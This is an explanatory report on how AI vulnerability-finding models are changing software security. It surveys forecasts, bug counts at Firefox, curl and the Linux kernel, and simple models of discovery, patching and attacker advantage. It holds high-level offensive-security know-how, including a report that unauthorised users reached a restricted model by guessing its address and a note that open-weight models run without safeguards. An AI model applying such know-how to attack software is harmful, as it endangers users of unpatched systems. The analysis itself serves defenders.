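Mozilla's forecast is the most optimistic. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, argued in April that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". He reasoned that attackers have the advantage when a bug takes an expert months to find, because they need only one, and that making bugs easier to find removes this advantage. Mozilla added that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen from Mythos.

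Chauvin also expects defenders to win in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, but only after a rough 2026 and 2027. Experts used to examine so little code that attackers and defenders rarely found the same bug, so attackers' finds usually stayed secret. Chauvin calls this sparse sampling. AI allows dense sampling, in which defenders search nearly all code and leave attackers few unknown bugs. The transition will be rough because every patch for released software reveals a flaw to attackers, and many devices rarely or never get updates.

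Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools such as fuzzers, found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed, and therefore that no later model will find as many. The guess depends on severe bugs usually being easy to spot once somebody reads the right code.

Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit that runs the certificate service Let's Encrypt, gives a faster timetable in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026). He suggests that projects with enough money and motivation might remove as many as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. He expects most other projects to be extremely vulnerable, because attackers can audit their code too.

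The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also expects attackers to benefit first and defenders later. This has some precedent. RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that new automation often does most of its damage before defenders adapt, and that earlier hacking tools such as Metasploit became standard equipment for defenders.

### Forecasts that fixing bugs one by one will fail

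In a theoretical companion paper to the kernel study, Beale draws on game theory to argue that AI destabilises the contest between attackers and defenders, so faster patching alone can't restore security.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) offers a mathematical model of how that could happen. In one version, the number of exploits stays under control only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the rate at which defenders discover vulnerabilities and the rate at which they patch them. This condition holds if attackers' growth rate is 1 and both defensive rates are 2. If AI then makes attackers four times as fast, patching five times as fast and discovery one and a half times as fast, the rates become 4, 10 and 3. Exploits now grow without limit because discovery is slower than attackers' growth, even though defenders have improved at both tasks. The paper's own numerical example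 has the same outcome. Open-source projects in 2026 had plenty of discoveries but too few repairs, and in the model slow patching is as harmful as slow discovery.

Others want to stop whole classes of bugs. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, describes an old application in which every database query allowed SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into the query. Gaynor's team wrote one safe function for running queries, moved every query to it and banned all other methods. This removed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two and kept them from coming back. By Gaynor's count, six of the ten most common causes of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 would allow similar fixes.

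Adam Chlipala, whose argument Sistany summarises, favours formal verification (proving mathematically that a program has some property) because a proof permanently rules out a category of bug. He argues that most software was safe only because experts didn't find it worth attacking, and that AI has removed that protection. Writing proofs used to take too much work for most projects. Galois, a company that sells formal methods, predicts in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI will do most of that work.

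Verified software can still have bugs, however. kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib and found two (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). One was a buffer overflow in the runtime software, which the proof assumed was correct. The other was a way to crash the program that the specification didn't cover, according to a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), which adds that both a fuzzer and Claude struggled to find errors in the verified code. Symbolic Software (2026) reports two errors in the specification of a verified cryptographic library and one in a proof, though it was in a public dispute with the library's developer.

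Proofs seem to leave attackers much less to exploit, but so far they cover little code. Lbath and colleagues cite one AI company's proofs that 239 entry points in 123 libraries can't crash, but the proofs hold only for inputs up to a certain size. The evidence for safer languages is better and comes mainly from Android, but they would have prevented only about a sixth of curl's 2026 vulnerabilities.

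### What the November 2026 survey measured

Lbath and colleagues gathered 53,057 sources and used AI agents to rate what LLM systems had done on real software. Their scale runs from A0, where the system contributes nothing, to A5, where it chooses its own targets. At A4, it completes a task on a given target without human help. They also rated systems by the share of their results that were correct, and about nine in ten correct counted as expert.

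Systems first found and confirmed vulnerabilities at A4 in June 2025 and reached expert accuracy in August that year. In May 2026, Mythos Preview reached expert accuracy on code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. Patching reached A4 in October 2025 and expert accuracy in September 2026. The September 2026 rating rests largely on an OpenAI service for selected partners, which had to undo 0.53% of its fixes.

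Two of the researchers scored the 16 most recent results and at first agreed with the AI agents on only 10. They then revised the rules, rescored everything and agreed on 15 of 16, but this was partly because the agents were now following the researchers' preferences. More importantly for the forecasts, the survey measures how many reports are right but not how many bugs a system misses, so a system could reach expert accuracy and still miss most of a program's bugs.

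The survey also includes a scenario in which growth in AI finds slows to a peak around the time three practitioners expect the surge to end, after which finds halve every 10 to 24 months. A year after the peak, finds would still be 44% to 71% of the maximum. Lbath and colleagues based this decline partly on the fuzzing record, so it isn't independent evidence that auditing will follow the same course.

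### How auditing differs from fuzzing

Fuzzers need harnesses, so bugs accumulate in code that no harness reaches, whereas AI auditors can start anywhere in the code. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic searched whole projects with a short script that ran the same prompt once for each source file, naming that file as the starting point. The model then checked each report in a separate run, and almost all of the reports it confirmed were right. Because this approach covers all the code from the start, it should find more bugs early than fuzzing did and fewer later, when less unexamined code remains. This forecast applies only where somebody pays to scan all the code.

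LLM auditors also recognise errors that don't crash a program. Years of fuzzing removed few of these bugs, so the early burst of discoveries is larger. Recognising them should also raise the steady rate, since in the long run a project finds bugs as fast as developers add ones that its tools can recognise. Chauvin expects models to have more trouble with race conditions, cryptographic protocols and use-after-free errors. However, kernel fixes that mention use-after-free errors rose almost eightfold in 2026, which is evidence against that part of the forecast.

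Scans cost more than fuzzing, and the price depends mainly on how much text the model reads and writes, which developers measure in tokens. Pesoli and colleagues give the cost as

cost = runs × (tokens read × price + tokens written × price) + tools

Suppose a model reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 for each file. At Claude Opus 4.6's listed prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, each file costs $1.50 to scan. Scanning the nearly 6,000 C++ files that Opus searched in Firefox would then cost about $9,000, or $45,000 at Mythos Preview's prices. The token counts are only illustrative, but at such prices few projects could afford to rescan all their code every day. Scanning only the files that change is much cheaper.

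Falling prices could keep the rate of finds high. Lbath and colleagues project that the cost of a finding will soon be falling 4.7-fold a year. In the 1/t model, the total number of bugs found grows as c times the logarithm of the search effort. If the same budget buys 4.7 times as much searching each year, each year adds

c × ln 4.7 ≈ 1.5c

With c = 100, that is about 155 bugs every year, whereas constant effort would find only about 10 in its tenth year. The rate stays steady only while the code still contains enough very hard bugs, but growing effort makes a quick fall to a low rate less likely.

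Lbath and colleagues cite shares of correct reports ranging from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library, in 2026. A project's share should fall as its bugs run out. If a scan always produces 50 false reports, 95% of its reports are right when it also finds 950 real bugs, but only 29% are right when it finds 20. Curl showed no such drop in November, when 41 of OSS Scanner's 45 reports described real problems.

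False reports would also make the quiet phase more work for maintainers than it is with fuzzing, because someone has to read them, whereas a fuzzer that finds nothing takes none of their time. Projects may respond by scanning less, and the low rate of finds that followed would be a poor measure of how many bugs remained.

The biggest difference from fuzzing is that models keep improving, while a given fuzzer's reach changes slowly unless people write new harnesses. In Firefox, Mythos found 271 security bugs after Opus 4.6 had found 22. Chauvin attributes much of the increase in Mythos's finds to code that nobody had searched with an earlier model. Even so, a new model can start a new burst of discoveries in code where the previous one had stopped finding much. A series of bursts, which may or may not get smaller, is therefore more likely than a single burst followed by a low rate.

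Firefox doesn't fit Chauvin's forecast well. Mythos found 180 high-severity bugs for Firefox 150, after Opus had found 14. If those 194 were 70–80% of the total, about 50 to 80 remained. Yet Firefox 159 alone fixed about 109 high-severity vulnerabilities in November. Chauvin's estimate doesn't hold for the browser as a whole, but it could still hold for the code that Mythos reviewed, because Mozilla had not searched every file in the spring and some of the bugs may be new.

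### Repeat scans and duplicate finds

A repeat scan with the same model and budget would settle much of this, but the best public record comes from two different tools run on curl. Mythos found about 21 real problems in May, and OSS Scanner found 41 in November, not counting 23 ordinary bugs that Stenberg had yet to analyse. Because the second scan found more, the removal-capture formula gives no estimate. The later tool may have been better, or Anthropic may have searched longer.

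Duplicate finds offer another way to estimate what remains. If two people search independently and find n1 and n2 bugs, with m in common, the total is roughly

N = n1 × n2 / m

For example, if they find 100 and 80 bugs, with 40 in common, the estimated total is 200. Together they have found 140, so about 60 would remain.

The estimate is too low if both searchers tend to find the same easy bugs. Suppose a program has 100 easy bugs and 1,000 hard ones, and each search finds 80% of the easy bugs and 2% of the hard ones. Each search finds 100 bugs, with about 64 in common. The formula gives a total of about 155, but the real total is 1,100. Heavy duplication can therefore mean that the easy bugs are running out while most of the hard ones remain.

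AI auditors may be especially likely to find bugs that others also find. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, calls many bugs "shallow" to LLMs and says maintainers can ignore a bad report because someone else will soon send a better one for the same flaw. Stenberg thinks others would probably have reported OSS Scanner's curl findings. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, according to Lbath and colleagues. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) had suggested that randomness in AI output could instead lead attackers and defenders to different bugs.

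OpenAI's November search of the kernel is the most useful measurement. About a third of the 948 flaws it found were already under public discussion. If OpenAI's search had been independent of the public's, this would mean that the public had found about a third of the comparable flaws still in the kernel. The true share is probably lower because both searches favour easy bugs, though private reports that OpenAI didn't know about would raise it. The search couldn't find flaws that developers had already fixed, so it doesn't show what share of the kernel's original flaws people had found.

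### Code written by AI

People wrote most new code during fuzzing's first decade, but AI can now produce it far faster. Stenberg describes a project that converted curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a few weeks for $8,600. During that time, curl merged a little over 200 bug fixes that the copy lacks. Such copies can keep old bugs in use after the original project has fixed them.

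The effect on security depends on how much code developers add, how many bugs each line contains and how quickly people find them. In the earlier example, a project that gained 40 bugs a year and found a fifth of its latent bugs each year settled at 200. If AI tripled the amount of new code at the same bug rate and an auditor found half the latent bugs each year, the total would settle at 240, slightly more than before, because better auditing would offset most of the extra bugs.

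There is still little evidence on how vulnerable AI-written code is. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark on which an LLM working alone introduced vulnerabilities while repairing software, but a benchmark of repairs can't give a rate for ordinary new code. Kernel data offers a rough measurement from real use. According to Beale, developers declared AI help in about 10% of the commits for version 7.3. Commits without a "Fixes:" tag written between October 2025 and September 2026 received 1.1 to 1.2 times the normal number of follow-up fixes. The yearly number of commits has stayed between 84,000 and 93,000 since 2023.

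AI has not yet caused a visible surge of bad code in the kernel. This is only limited reassurance, since kernel maintainers review changes more strictly than most projects do and may have been too busy with old code to find every new bug. Nobody can reliably compare AI-written commits with the rest, because so many of them lacked the kernel's tag for AI help.

AI auditors could also miss the mistakes that AI tends to make. Lbath and colleagues cite an experiment in which LLMs wrote three versions of each program. Running independent versions side by side is safer because they rarely fail on the same input. The LLM versions delivered only 43% of that benefit because their mistakes overlapped. If a model has similar blind spots when writing and reviewing code, AI audits will remove fewer bugs from new AI-written code than from human code.

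### Attackers with similar tools

Attackers can fuzz too, and Chauvin notes that they often look for bugs in places fuzzers haven't reached. Large-scale AI auditing started with restricted models, which gave selected defenders a head start, but other models soon became available. Schneier notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found the publicly available GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that AISLE reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. The Next Web reports that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced by guessing its web address.

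Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a company's safeguards. Lbath and colleagues estimate that such models match closed models' security scores about eight months later, and other evaluators put the gap at four to seven months. The open-weight GLM 5.3 came out four months after Mythos reached its first partners. In Anthropic's test on browser vulnerabilities, GLM 5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.

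Vendors take about four months to fix a bug. In Lbath and colleagues' sample from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that reports vulnerabilities to vendors, the median time from report to release was 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. A vendor with four months of early access to a restricted model therefore had time for about one round of fixes before attackers could get a similar model, and users still had to install those fixes.

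Chauvin's idea of sparse and dense sampling can show what happens when both sides have the same tool. Suppose software has N vulnerabilities, attackers and defenders each independently find a share p, and users receive fixes for a share f of what defenders find. The number that attackers can use is

N × p × (1 − f × p)

If software has 1,000 vulnerabilities and defenders fix every one they find (f = 1), attackers have about 20 left to exploit when each side finds 2%, 250 when each finds half, and 90 when each finds 90%. This matches Chauvin's forecast that attackers gain at first and lose ground later.

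The later improvement depends on how many of the bugs found get fixed. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the vulnerabilities reported to them in bulk. If fixes reach users for a quarter of the bugs defenders find (f = 0.25), attackers have about 700 bugs when each side finds 90%. Attackers' supply keeps growing as the tools improve unless fixes reach users for more than half of what defenders find. If both sides use the same model, their finds overlap more, which helps defenders, but only slightly if few bugs get fixed. With f still at 0.25, attackers would have 675 bugs even if both sides found exactly the same ones.

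Attackers don't seem to have used this advantage widely so far. The time from a vulnerability's publication to known attacks has not shortened, although Lbath and colleagues cite experiments in which AI turned public fixes into attacks within hours. Niels Provos, a long-time security engineer, doubts that AI discovery will change as much as the headlines suggest. According to Resilient Cyber's *You don't need a frontier model to find zero days*, he showed that ordinary models can also find unknown flaws, but he argues that companies already have more known vulnerabilities than they can handle.

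### What each forecast predicts for 2027

Several forecasts allow for a high number of finds in 2027, so the total alone won't separate them. These predictions would.

| Forecast | Distinctive prediction for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Mozilla | Newer models find almost nothing serious in old code that Mozilla has already audited. |
| Chauvin | Newer models still find some old severe bugs in code that Mythos reviewed, but fewer than Mythos did. Attacks rise on published flaws that users haven't patched. |
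| ISRG | Well-funded projects have about a twentieth of their old bugs left, and attackers concentrate on projects that nobody has audited. |
| Beale | Faster patching doesn't reduce successful attacks. |
| Gaynor and Chlipala | Audits keep finding the same kinds of bug, except where developers have closed off a whole class. |
| Fuzzing's pattern repeated | Finds fall soon after a project's first thorough audit and then stay low, even when new models come out. |

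ISRG's forecast already looks too optimistic. With less than a month of 2026 left, Firefox and curl are still fixing large numbers of vulnerabilities. The two projects also seem unlikely to repeat fuzzing's pattern, since discoveries rose again in the fall, after months of auditing.

Beale's forecast and Chauvin's will be harder to tell apart, because attacks could rise in 2027 under either one. The type of attack matters more than the total number, because Chauvin expects attackers to find fewer unknown flaws in thoroughly audited software even while they make more use of published ones.
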